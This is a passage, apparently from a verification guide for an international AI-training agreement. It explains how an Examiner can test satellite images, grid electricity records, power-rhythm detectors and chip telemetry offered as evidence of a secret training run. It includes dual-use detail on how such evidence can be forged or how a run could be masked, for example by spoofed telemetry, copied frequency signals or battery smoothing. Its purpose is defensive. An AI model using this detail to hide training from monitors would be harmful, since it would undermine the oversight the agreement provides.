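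Such a mistake could do real harm. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that in May the United States imposed sanctions on the genuine MizarVision and two other Chinese companies for providing satellite imagery to Iran. An Examiner should therefore look up a provider's contact details independently and never rely on an address in the file.

Digital signatures would make it much quicker to check a picture's origin. The provider would hash the image, sign the hash with a secret key, and publish a matching key so that anyone could check the signature. Changing a single pixel would make the signature invalid. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026) suggests using such cryptographic records alongside other checks, but an Examiner can't count on an image having one. Cropping an image or taking a screenshot of it also removes the signature,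 so a missing signature isn't evidence of forgery. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the secret key signed the file. It would not expose a false caption under a genuine picture, or a fake signed by a provider that the accusing state controls.

If the picture came from a spy satellite, the Examiner has no company to ask about it, but can still request commercial images of the same site from the same days and check whether the accuser's picture, which may be blurred, is consistent with them.

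### Orbits and archives

The next check is whether the named satellite could have taken the picture. Its orbit is available in a two-line element set, a short public record from which free software calculates a satellite's position at a given moment. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of imaging satellites, publishes this data for its own satellites, and Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, counted 97 of them still in orbit in September. A typical imaging satellite travels about 7.5 kilometers a second, so if the stated time is wrong by ten minutes, the satellite was some 4,500 kilometers from where it needed to be. Passing this test is weak evidence that an image is genuine, because a forger can look up the same orbit, and anyone who alters a genuine image can keep its correct time.

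The Examiner then searches for a picture that a forger might have started from. Google Earth keeps dated images of most places, and a reverse image search can find copies elsewhere online.

An archive search exposed a well-known fake from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. In early March the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW found that the "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image from February 10, 2025, but it showed the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "after" picture was a copy altered with AI. The Taipei Times reported that one clue was a row of parked cars, which were in identical positions in the Google Earth image and in the picture supposedly taken more than a year later.

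*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) describes two other signs of fabrication. The "after" picture included buildings missing from the "before" picture, and it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI adds to images it makes or edits. But the match with the archive was enough by itself and did not require anyone to judge whether the damage looked realistic.

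Yet Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there, though the details differed from those in the fake. Summers also cites an Al Jazeera report that two missiles had hit Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar. Just as the forgery did not disprove these attacks, a fake image of a data center does not clear the accused state. The Examiner should exclude the image and judge the accusation on the remaining evidence.

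An archive search won't find a source picture if AI generated the whole scene, but the Examiner can still compare the scene with the real site. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, exposed another fake picture of a destroyed radar in Qatar by showing that the radar in it looked nothing like the real one in satellite images.

### Shadows, seasons and vehicles

If the archives don't settle the matter, the Examiner looks for contradictions inside the picture. The date, time and location determine the sun's position, and so the direction and length of every shadow. On level ground:

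shadow length = height ÷ tan(sun's elevation)

At 40 degrees north, close to Horinger's latitude, the noon sun is about 73 degrees above the horizon in late June and 27 degrees in late December. A 12-meter building casts a noon shadow of about 4 meters in June and 24 meters in December, a difference that is easy to measure in an image with half-meter pixels. The Examiner can't use shadows to tell late March from late September, because the sun takes nearly the same path on both dates, but can compare the crops, leaves and snow with those in a free Sentinel-2 image from the alleged week.

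Vehicles, cranes and piles of building material move from day to day. If they are in exactly the same places in two images supposedly taken weeks apart, somebody probably made one image from the other. If the satellite said to have taken an image normally produces colored smears on moving vehicles and running fans, an image that allegedly shows a data center in operation should have them.

These checks work best on invented scenes and false dates. When someone has added an object to a genuine image, nearly all the shadows and vehicles are real, so only that object can reveal the forgery.

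### A second satellite, radar and heat

To check any permanent feature, the Examiner can order a new picture from a different company, preferably in a different country. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for one image, according to CJR. Suppose the accuser's picture shows four transformers and the new one shows two. The accuser may reply that the accused state removed the others. Removing transformers takes heavy cranes and leaves empty concrete pads, and archived images taken between the dates of the two pictures may show the cranes or the pads.

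Inventing a whole building is harder still. Epoch AI reports that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to roughly full operation. If a similar building exists, dozens of free satellite images should show it under construction.

A new image can't show whether the fans were running last March, so the Examiner needs images from the alleged dates. Radar and thermal satellites may have recorded the site even if no ordinary camera did. A radar satellite sends out its own pulses and measures the echo, so it works at night and through cloud. Metal equipment often reflects these pulses strongly. Free radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 could confirm that a building or a large generator yard existed on a given date, but they would not distinguish a single cooling unit.

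A site drawing 22 MW should have cooling equipment that looks warm in thermal images, so equipment that stayed cold throughout the alleged run would be strong evidence against the accusation. However, free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 meters wide, which mix a small data center with the roads and fields around it. Epoch AI sometimes uses much sharper thermal images from drones, but the accused state may not permit a flight. Even a clear heat reading shows only that the site was using power, which it would also do for lawful work.

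### When companies withhold images

During the Iran war, many of these checks became slower or impossible. On March 6, 2026, Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days, and on March 11 it extended the delay to two weeks. On April 4 it indefinitely stopped releasing images of the conflict zone after the US government asked all satellite companies to do so (Shakil, 2026). Vantor also limited access but said it was not acting on a government request. Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

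The restrictions have since returned. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported a new government request on November 29. By December 2 companies were complying, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), and the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

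Carlos Gonzalez of the research group Bellingcat said that even a two-week delay in access to satellite images slowed checks and lowered the certainty his team could reach at first. His remarks appear in *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), which the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted from Storybench. The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated fakes in the first two weeks of the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

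Other satellites partly filled the gap. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) recounts how the Washington Post tested images of damaged American bases released by Iranian state-affiliated media. The reporters located 128 of the images, checked 109 against Sentinel-2, and laid the images over the most recent high-resolution Planet pictures they could get. They judged the Iranian images genuine, though CJR notes that newer Planet images would have allowed full confidence. A newspaper aligned with the same government had published the Bahrain fake two months earlier, so an Examiner should test each image separately, whoever supplied it.

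A two-week delay is tolerable because a data center will stand for years, but a hold of several months could leave the Examiner without images while governments are deciding whether to retaliate. The US government is these companies' main customer, and it might be the accuser. An agreement's technical body could reduce this risk by regularly buying and storing images of declared sites from companies in several countries. Kevin O'Connell, a US space-commerce official, said that China could easily supply its own pictures of the areas that American companies withhold.

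### Photographs from the ground

An indoor photograph can show details that satellites can't, such as server labels, cabling and the number of racks. But one data hall looks much like another, so a genuine photograph with a false caption could be very convincing. Summers found the same kind of trick in the Iran war, when a commentator posted a video of a 2015 fire at a residential building in Sharjah as footage of a CIA headquarters burning in Dubai. A reverse image search can expose such reuse only if the original is already online, and photographs of secure server rooms rarely are.

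The Examiner should ask for the camera's original file and the pictures taken just before and after it. A photographer who stood in the hall will usually have several, and the doors, pillars and cable trays should be in consistent positions across them. Inspectors can look for the same features if they visit the site. An expert can also compare the photograph with others from the same camera, because each image sensor has a fixed pattern of tiny differences in sensitivity between pixels. The rack count and any legible serial numbers should match the rest of the evidence.

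The Examiner should trace a photograph back to the person who took it, because a news agency's name doesn't prove that it is authentic. The Decoder reports that Der Spiegel removed several pictures of Iran that were very probably AI-generated. They came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labeling them as such.

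### Why automated detectors come last

A detector is a program trained on many real and fake images to estimate whether a new one is fake. A separate test is to search the image for a watermark such as SynthID. Finding SynthID is strong evidence that somebody used Google's AI, but its absence proves little because other image generators may not add it.

Detectors of fake satellite images can do very well in laboratory tests. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two detectors on a collection of about 138,000 satellite images, with fakes generated by two older AI methods. The better detector, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture to each other, classified 95.11 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02 percent for a more traditional network. But the roughly 6,900 test images came from the same two datasets as the training images, so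 this result is weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on images from a new satellite or fakes made by a new method.

A forger who wants to frame a state will probably keep most of a genuine image and change a small part. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026) describes a set of 60 images built to represent this problem. Thirty are genuine. The researchers altered the other 30 by pasting in a random square from another image (ten images), pasting in a recognizable object such as a building (ten), or having AI redraw part of the scene (ten). They argue that many older fakes are too easy to detect because they are visibly blurred or warped. The paper reports no detector scores, and 30 altered images would be too few to measure a detector's accuracy precisely.

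A high score on wholly artificial pictures may not carry over to these images, because the pasted squares can be very small. The smallest are 16 pixels wide, which is 5 to 16 meters on the ground, about the size of a truck or a large cooling unit. Yerzhanuly's detectors shrink every test image to 224 pixels wide, which would reduce such a square to less than one pixel in the largest source images, which are 4,096 pixels wide. An Examiner could cut an image that large into about 330 small tiles and test each at full size. But if the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine tiles, it would raise about 16 false alarms in a genuine image.

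In November the laboratory published stronger evidence with a much larger collection. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, gathered 18,410 images and tested five detectors. When they trained a detector called AIDE on the dataset that supplied most of Yerzhanuly's images, it scored 100 percent on other images from that dataset and 54 percent on the new collection, where guessing would score 50. Training on the new collection helped, but most of the detectors still did worse on unfamiliar material. The table gives the share of images that each classified correctly after that training:

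| Detector | Genuine, familiar sources | Genuine, new sources | Fake, familiar generators | Fake, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 82% | 99% | 79% |
| Co-SPY | 90% | 54% | 100% | 83% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 93% | 99% | 72% |
| SimLBR | 93% | 79% | 95% | 78% |
| UnivFD | 55% | 68% | 75% | 72% |

Co-SPY flagged 272 of 333 genuine images from one new source as fake, even though much of its training data came from the same four satellites. Cloudy, low-contrast and featureless scenes were among the hardest for the detectors. An Examiner relying on Co-SPY might therefore have rejected genuine evidence because of the weather or the way the provider processed the picture. DINOv3-sup flagged far fewer genuine images but caught only 101 of 333 fakes from RSPaint, a program that redraws part of a real image.

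Some programs try to mark the altered pixels, which gives the Examiner a spot to inspect. The Oak Ridge team scored them with F1, a measure that is 1 when a program marks exactly the altered area and falls when it misses part of that area or marks anything else. A program called TruFor scored 0.95 on the dataset it had trained on and 0.27 on the new one. Retraining raised the second score to 0.80, but the team tested it only on kinds of edits used in the retraining. Even then, it scored 0.64 on images where an object had been copied from one part to another. This is a serious weakness for data centers, where rows of genuine cooling units look like copies of each other. If a program marks one of those units, the Examiner should check that spot against the provider's original or another satellite's image before calling it a forgery.

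## Testing electricity records against the grid

Electricity records can show how much power a data center drew in every hour of an alleged run, whereas a thermal image can show only that it drew power on one day. The fastest instruments detect changes within a second. Several organizations measure the same current with their own meters and clocks, so a forger who alters one record also has to account for the others.

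### Who measures the power

The site operator has meters at the server racks, at the main switchboard and at the grid connection, where the utility also has its own billing meter. A substation upstream lowers the transmission voltage for the site and its neighbors, and the grid operator monitors the power flowing through it. Many substations also have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record voltage, current and frequency with timestamps synchronized to satellite time.

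Frequency is nearly the same at every wall socket on a grid, so anyone can monitor it without access to this equipment. *Wide-area Frequency as a Criterion for Digital Audio Recording Authentication* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) describes FNET, a monitoring network at the University of Tennessee, and analyzes the frequency of the four North American grids.

| Who records | What they record | How often | What the record can test |
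|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Power at racks, switchboard and grid connection | Varies with the meter | Energy balance; training rhythm if the meter is fast enough |
| Utility | Energy sold to each customer | Usually every 15 to 60 minutes | Energy balance |
| Grid operator's control system | Power through each substation | About once a second | Energy balance; movement shared by several sites |
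| Grid operator's PMUs | Voltage, current, frequency | 30 or 60 times a second | Date; training rhythm |
| Independent monitors | Frequency | Once a second or faster | Date |

Suppose a forger raises a site's recorded load from 12 MW to the 22 MW in the invented file. If the higher load were real, the utility should have billed for the extra 10 MW, and the substation should have supplied it. If the altered record includes grid frequency, its readings should match those from independent monitors for the whole period.

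If the accused state owns both the utility and the grid operator, it could alter both sets of records to match and clear itself. The Examiner should therefore test records offered in the state's defense the same way as records offered against it. A frequency monitor in a neighboring country on the same grid is outside that state's control, but its data can only be used to date a record, not to measure how much power the site used.

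The Examiner also needs to know where each instrument was installed. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents, Cheerla (2026) warns that evidence gathered at one point in the power supply does not by itself establish what happened at another. For example, an accuser who measured one rack's load and multiplied it by 2,000 has only estimated the site's load.

### The balance test

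Electricity that enters a substation must leave it again, apart from a small part that turns to heat in the wires and transformers. Over any period:

energy supplied by the substation = energy metered at all its customers + losses

The invented site would use about 32 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 60 days at 22 MW. Suppose its substation supplied 50 GWh in that time, other customers used 29 GWh and the utility calculates losses of 1 GWh. That leaves 20 GWh for the site, an average of 14 MW. Unless the site had another source of power, the accuser's record is 12 GWh too high.

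Losses are usually a few percent, and engineers can calculate them from the lines and transformers. In this example, a 1 percent error in the substation's total would be half a GWh, too small to explain the gap. At a substation that supplies 500 MW, the same percentage error would be 7 GWh over the 60 days, more than a fifth of what the accused site allegedly used. The test is therefore much more sensitive for a site with its own substation than for a site that shares a large one.

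The Examiner should run the test for each hour as well as for the whole period. A forger could get the total right by luck or careful arithmetic, but a forged hourly record has to fit the substation's readings in all 1,440 hours, including any in which a line failed or a neighboring factory shut down.

Passing the test shows only that the site used the energy, so the test can't expose a forger who lies about what a lawful data center used it for.

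### Dating a record by the grid's frequency

Two tests use the word "frequency", and people often confuse them. Mains current alternates at close to 50 or 60 cycles a second across the whole grid, and small variations in that frequency can reveal when someone made a recording. A training run makes a single building's power use rise and fall roughly once a second, which can suggest what kind of work was being done there.

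The grid's frequency falls slightly when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Since millions of people switch things on and off, it wanders unpredictably by hundredths of a hertz (Hz, cycles per second). All generators on a connected grid turn together, so the pattern is almost the same everywhere on that grid. A recording that captures the pattern can be matched to an archive in four steps:

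1. Extract the frequency from the questioned record, usually as one value per second.
2. Choose a reference archive from the same grid, preferably one that neither the accuser nor the accused controls.
3. Slide the record along the archive and calculate how closely the two agree at each position.
4. Compare the best match with the next best, and consider that the true date may be missing from the archive.

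A common measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient:

r(k) = Σ [f(n) − f̄][g(n + k) − ḡ] ÷ √( Σ [f(n) − f̄]² × Σ [g(n + k) − ḡ]² )

Here f is the readings in the questioned record, g is the readings in the archive, k is the number of seconds by which the Examiner has shifted one relative to the other, and the bars mark averages. The value of r is 1 if the two curves have exactly the same shape and near 0 if they are unrelated.

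Forensic examiners developed the method for sound recordings, because recorders often pick up a faint mains hum. SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* (2014), from a US working group on digital evidence, credits Grigoras with the first proof of concept, in continental Europe, and Cooper with a full protocol for the separate British grid. By then, examiners had used the method in some European cases. It was harder to apply in the United States, because the frequencies of the eastern, western and Texan grids vary independently and each grid needs its own archive.

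The same method can date video or sound from inside a data hall, as well as any electrical record that contains frequency. It can't date a utility bill or a chart of megawatts every 15 minutes, because neither contains frequency. A raw voltage waveform needs more than two samples per cycle, or over 120 a second on a 60 Hz grid, and several hundred a second are better. If the instrument has already calculated the frequency, one value a second is enough.

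SWGDE set no minimum record length and listed length and sampling rate among the things researchers still had to test. Successive readings resemble each other, so ten minutes of data holds much less information than 600 independent numbers would. A year's archive also has more than 31 million possible starting positions, and a short record may fit several of them by chance. If the accuser names the date and the clocks could be wrong by up to five minutes either way, the Examiner has only about 600 positions to check.

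Ten minutes of clean data is a reasonable minimum for checking a stated date, and an hour is better. The Examiner can test whether the chosen length is enough by taking random stretches of that length from the archive, hiding their dates from the analyst, and counting how often the analyst gets the dates wrong. The trial should include stretches from the same hour on different days, because SWGDE warns that daily routines make them look alike. A genuine 60-day record has hundreds of hours to sample, which also helps expose a record assembled from several periods.

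Large disturbances give a quicker check. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia that had been drawing about 3,800 MW switched to backup power after a fault on a transmission line. The loss of demand raised the frequency of the eastern US grid to 60.092 Hz, according to Cheerla. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) gives a peak of 60.047 Hz for a similar event on July 10, 2024. A frequency record supposedly from that grid that covers either event should show the rise.

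A clear mismatch is strong evidence against the stated date, provided the site was connected to the grid at the time. The search may also recover the real date, for instance if someone relabeled the records of a lawful run. A match is much weaker evidence that a record is genuine. SWGDE warned that people with access to reference data could add a false frequency signal to a recording, and noted that restricting access might be pointless because anybody can record the grid's frequency from a wall socket.

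A copied signal may still contain the wrong local details. Garg, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2021), in *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals*, recorded the mains at the same time in several American cities. The curves agreed closely overall, but their fastest variations differed, and differed more the farther apart the cities were. From 15 minutes of these differences, the team could estimate the distance between Princeton and Atlanta with an average error of about 24 miles. The method needs a very clean signal, so it is more promising for an electrical record than for the hum in a video. Even without this method, if the accuser's record is identical to a public archive, somebody copied it, because two real instruments in different cities should never agree to the last decimal.

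### The rhythm of a training run

The chips in a training run draw less power while exchanging data than while computing. They all switch between the two at the same time because every chip has to wait for the slowest, so the run's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that researchers call the iteration cadence.

Ko and Zhu (2025) turned this into a two-phase power model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and its length varies randomly by around 10 percent. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange phase. They based these values on published measurements of chips and data centers because operators do not share facility-scale recordings.

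In its simplest form, with N chips, the model is:

high phase = other load + N × computing power ÷ efficiency

low phase = other load + N × exchange power ÷ efficiency

The swing is the difference between them. With the wattages and 90 percent efficiency used earlier for the site's power, an H100 that falls to idle adds (700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 = 667 watts (W) to the swing. The 16,000 chips in the invented file would together add about 11 MW.

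That is an upper bound because real chips stay above idle while they exchange data, as Chaudhary and colleagues explain in their paper on grid resonance. With Ko and Zhu's 30 percent drop, the swing would be 3.7 MW. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile in which the computing load falls by half, which would give 6 MW here. A record showing a 30 MW swing from these chips is therefore wrong, but one showing 4 MW could be genuine.

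Even the smaller swing is easy to see near the site, where it is a sixth of the 22 MW load. The larger swing, 11 MW, is half. At a substation that supplies 100 MW, the two swings would be 4 and 11 percent of the load. The utility may already be watching for such swings. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits them to 10 MW in any narrow frequency band between 0.1 and 5 Hz.

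The effect on the whole grid's frequency is tiny by comparison. The event of July 2026 gives the scale. If the grid started near 60 Hz, the loss of 3,800 MW raised its frequency by about 0.092 Hz, so a lasting change of 11 MW would move it by:

0.092 Hz × 11 ÷ 3,800 ≈ 0.0003 Hz

That is about 1/200 of the 0.054 Hz deviation that operators on that grid use as a trigger limit. A training swing also reverses within a second, so the grid has less time to respond. An accuser who claims to have found this run in frequency readings from a distant city would need to explain how they detected it and how they traced it to a particular building.

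The same change in load shifts the frequency of a small grid more than that of a large one. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that Ireland's grid frequency rose from about 50.02 to 50.341 Hz when data centers in Dublin dropped 387 MW of load in May 2025. At that rate, a change of 11 MW would shift Ireland's frequency by 0.009 Hz, about 30 times as much as it would shift the American grid's.

A swing can also have a larger effect if it matches a natural oscillation of the grid, because repeated small pushes build up. In the simulated New England system that Chaudhary and colleagues used, which had a natural rhythm of 0.6 Hz and little damping, 66,900 chips with power use swinging at exactly that rhythm would move the grid's frequency by 0.05 Hz. At the same ratio, 16,000 chips would move it by 0.012 Hz. A power plant has had a similar effect. In 2019 a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200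 MW oscillation, and 50 MW of it reached New England. A claim to have detected training at a distance is therefore not always absurd, but the accuser should show that the run's rhythm matched one of the grid's own.

### Detecting the rhythm with a meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector designed for this rhythm. It uses a meter at the site's input, which needs much less access than probes on single chips.

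The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. One overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for hours, and a test that waits for a peak at one fixed frequency will lose it. The detector instead divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz is in each frame. It then searches for the brightest path through all the frames, with a penalty each time the path jumps to another frequency:

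score = average brightness along the path − average penalty for jumps

Training leaves a bright, slowly bending line, so it scores high. The fluctuations from ordinary inference are spread over many frequencies because requests arrive and finish at different times. One simulated inference record in the paper scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues set that threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute windows without a large training run would raise a false alarm. When the operator did not try to conceal the run, the detector found all training windows with moderate drift and at least 96 percent with very strong drift. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98 percent to 23 percent as drift increased to the moderate level.

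The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only a third of the training windows. Meters that filter out fast changes before sampling need to take about 3.4 readings a second. Billing data and many control-room records have too few readings for this test. A claim to have found a one-per-second rhythm in 15-minute readings is either a serious mistake or an invention.

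All these results come from simulation. Measurements from real H100 clusters support the basic pattern, since Chaudhary and colleagues cite production jobs whose power swings by tens of megawatts at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. But nobody has yet tried this detector on power data from a real multi-chip training run, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measured records to check their model of inference against. The slower swings also fall below the frequency band that the detector searches, so finding nothing does not rule out training at a site.

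Sixty days contain 17,280 five-minute windows. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector would wrongly flag about 170 of them at an innocent site, and an accuser could present any one of them as evidence. The Examiner should demand the continuous record and ask how many windows the detector flagged in total. Kimpson and colleagues also devised a way to combine a day's windows into one decision. In 2,000 simulated days with no large training run, it raised three false alarms.

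### Loads that resemble training

A high score shows that the site's power use has a persistent rhythm, but not that anyone trained a model. This creates the main risk of a wrong or staged accusation. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent causes of such a rhythm. A large batch of inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model, can make chips compute and transfer data in step. Servers that specialize in reading users' prompts can do the same, as can a program that sends requests at regular intervals. A scientific calculation unrelated to AI can also repeat a similar cycle.

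The hardware can also cause regular power swings of its own. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the researchers measured a swing between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. These swings should matter less in a large cluster because the cards' controllers are not synchronized. Their combined size should grow with the square root of the number of chips, while training swings grow in proportion to the number of chips. With 16,000 chips, the hardware swings should be about 126 times weaker relative to training swings than with a single chip.

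Real grid records contain several oscillations that are hard to attribute. Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz in a year-long record and first took it for a grid stability problem. Cheerla reports that it was a data center load switching up and down. That frequency is within both the band Kimpson and colleagues search and the range of the A100's power management, so an investigator cannot identify the cause from the frequency alone. *From Grid to Chip* lists a 2023 case even closer to a training cadence, in which a data center's power electronics unintentionally cycled once a second.

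Dominion also recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz that lasted nearly two hours. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* says investigators traced it to one campus among several on the affected substations. According to Cheerla, the owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery-backed units that protect servers from a power cut. The oscillation was about ten times too fast for a training cadence. The case is good evidence that investigators can use PMU records to trace an oscillation to a particular facility, and that the source may be backup equipment unrelated to what the chips were computing.

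Gravitational-wave researchers face the same difficulty and discard signals that match a catalogue of known instrument noise. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data center. An innocent operator could help by repeating the lawful job under observation. If the job produces the same rhythm on the same chips and meter, the original record loses most of its value as evidence for the accusation.

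The researchers deliberately excluded loads that reproduce the power pattern of training without any training, reasoning that an operator hiding a run gains nothing from manufacturing evidence of it. A forger trying to frame that operator, however, would benefit. A dishonest insider, or a customer who rents much of the site, might be able to stage such a load. The meter readings would then be accurate, the energy would balance, and the grid frequency would match the claimed date. Because no electricity record could show that the load was staged, the Examiner would have to find out who ordered the job and what the chips computed.

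A genuine rhythm also doesn't show how large the training run was. An agreement may allow fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, or training below a threshold, and both can trigger the detector. Five minutes of the rhythm is not evidence of 60 days of training, and even a continuous rhythm does not establish the total FLOP.

### Looking for one run across several substations

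An accuser might claim that one training run was spread over several buildings. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried to find this kind of coordination in the one-second power readings that grid operators already collect through their control systems, known as SCADA.

The method removes slow changes from each substation's readings and then asks how much of the remaining movement the substations share. It expresses the answer as a synchronization index. For N substations with equally large variations and the same correlation r between every pair:

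index = [1 + (N − 1) × r] ÷ N

With three substations, the index is one third if their readings vary independently and 1 if they vary exactly together. An alarm sounds when the index stays high for long enough. The calculation also estimates how much each substation contributes to the shared variation.

The researchers simulated three data centers of 200 to 250 MW each on a model of the New England grid for 800 seconds. The alarm went off in 52 percent of the windows they had labeled as synchronized and falsely in 20.8 percent of the others, so it was only 2.5 times as likely to go off in a synchronized window as in an ordinary one. The alarm detected five of the 13 separate episodes and missed mostly short ones. The researchers based the labels on correlations in the same simulated readings, so the test did not measure how well the method identifies a known training run.

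A shared cooling cycle alone raised the ordinary index from one third to about 0.52. Hot weather, a fault on the grid or a common daily schedule might also make electricity use at unrelated sites rise and fall together. The method can help an Examiner choose which substations to examine more closely, but an alarm from it should carry little weight in an accusation. It also can't test a single building like the one in the invented file, because it needs at least two sites to compare.

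### Generators, batteries and power smoothing

On-site equipment complicates both the balance test and the search for a training rhythm. A site with gas turbines or diesel generators can use more electricity than the substation supplied, so the Examiner needs to add the generators' output to the substation's supply. If an accuser explains a 12 GWh gap this way, the Examiner should ask for evidence of the machines and their fuel.

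Batteries affect the balance less over a long period. They can move consumption from one hour to another, but they can discharge only energy they have already taken in, so over 60 days they add only their losses. An hourly balance should include their charging records.

Measurements at the grid connection may also not show why a load changed. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple steady-state model to show that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can produce identical voltage and current there. A reading at 80 percent of normal could mean that all the equipment was connected and doing 80 percent of its usual work, or that one fifth of it had moved to backup power while the chips kept computing. Faster recorders can sometimes distinguish the two, because equipment disconnects more abruptly than a workload declines. A gap in the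 grid's record therefore does not prove that a training run stopped. Cheerla notes that a site that has switched to generators typically cannot reconnect for 20 to 30 minutes, and in July 2024 some of the Virginia load stayed off the grid for hours.

While a site runs on its own generators, its electricity follows their frequency rather than the grid's, so a genuine recording from that period would fail the dating test. Before treating a mismatch as proof of a false date, the Examiner should check the switching records for the same minutes. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can cause a similar problem, since some rebuild the alternating current before passing it to the servers. The best place to record the frequency is on the grid side of the UPS.

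Rapid changes in load can disrupt the grid, so data centers may also install batteries or other devices to smooth them. The record at the grid connection may then show little or no cadence, even during a lawful, declared run. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings remain, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the swings.

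A new meter cannot measure past power use, but an Examiner can find out when the smoothing equipment entered service and whether it was running on the dates in question. If it was, the accuser needs to explain a substation record that shows the full 11 MW swing.

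## Testing chip telemetry and signed hardware reports

Electricity records cannot show what a site's chips computed, so an accuser may add data from the chips. Most of it will be unsigned telemetry, which anybody can edit. Some chips can also produce signed reports, called attestations. The signature makes them much harder to forge, but even a valid attestation establishes little about training.

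### Telemetry

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine basic readings available from every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Software on the server collects and saves these readings, once a second in the study, but the chip does not sign them.

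The operator controls that software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the software could report values that nobody measured or replay readings from a permitted job. An outside forger needs neither control of the software nor access to the chips, because an exported log is only a table of numbers. An export is therefore weak evidence against the accused state if it shows 16,000 busy chips, and equally weak evidence in its defense if it shows the same chips idle. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers designed the performance counters on current chips for debugging. Of three designs for measuring computation on a chip, Ansari considers reusing those counters the weakest against an adversary.

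The Examiner can still look for mistakes. Recording nine quantities every second from 16,000 chips for 60 days produces about 750 billion numbers, so the accuser will probably hold only an excerpt and should explain who selected it. In a real excerpt, some readings are missing, and temperature lags behind power because metal takes time to warm up and cool down. Readings from chips doing the same work also differ slightly, so if two chips have identical readings for an hour, somebody copied one set from the other.

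Genuine telemetry from another company's lawful run would pass all of those checks. It would still have to match the accused operator's equipment, including the chips' identifiers and the power that other meters recorded. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, with the two clocks agreeing to within half a second. In the invented file, 16,000 chips reporting 700 watts each would account for 11.2 MW, and the site's meters should show at least that much at the same moments.

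Signed telemetry would be much better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari say it would need a way of reading the counters that the operator cannot alter, a signature from a key in the hardware, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. Each signed message would also have to include a fresh random number, so that nobody could present old readings as new. These measures would stop outsiders from inventing telemetry in an innocent operator's name. Current Nvidia chips sign a description of the chip, but not a record of its work.

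### How a chip signs a report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and *EnclaveX* both describe the procedure for Nvidia's chips. The procedure is part of a mode called confidential computing, in which the chip protects a customer's data from the server's owner. A cluster that runs without this mode may leave no signed reports, so their absence is not suspicious.

1. **Key.** Each chip contains a secret key, fused into the hardware, that no other chip should have. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
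2. **Second key.** When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The result is a second key for signing reports. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the first key then signs a certificate for the second.
3. **Challenge.** The person checking the chip sends it a fresh random number, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains.
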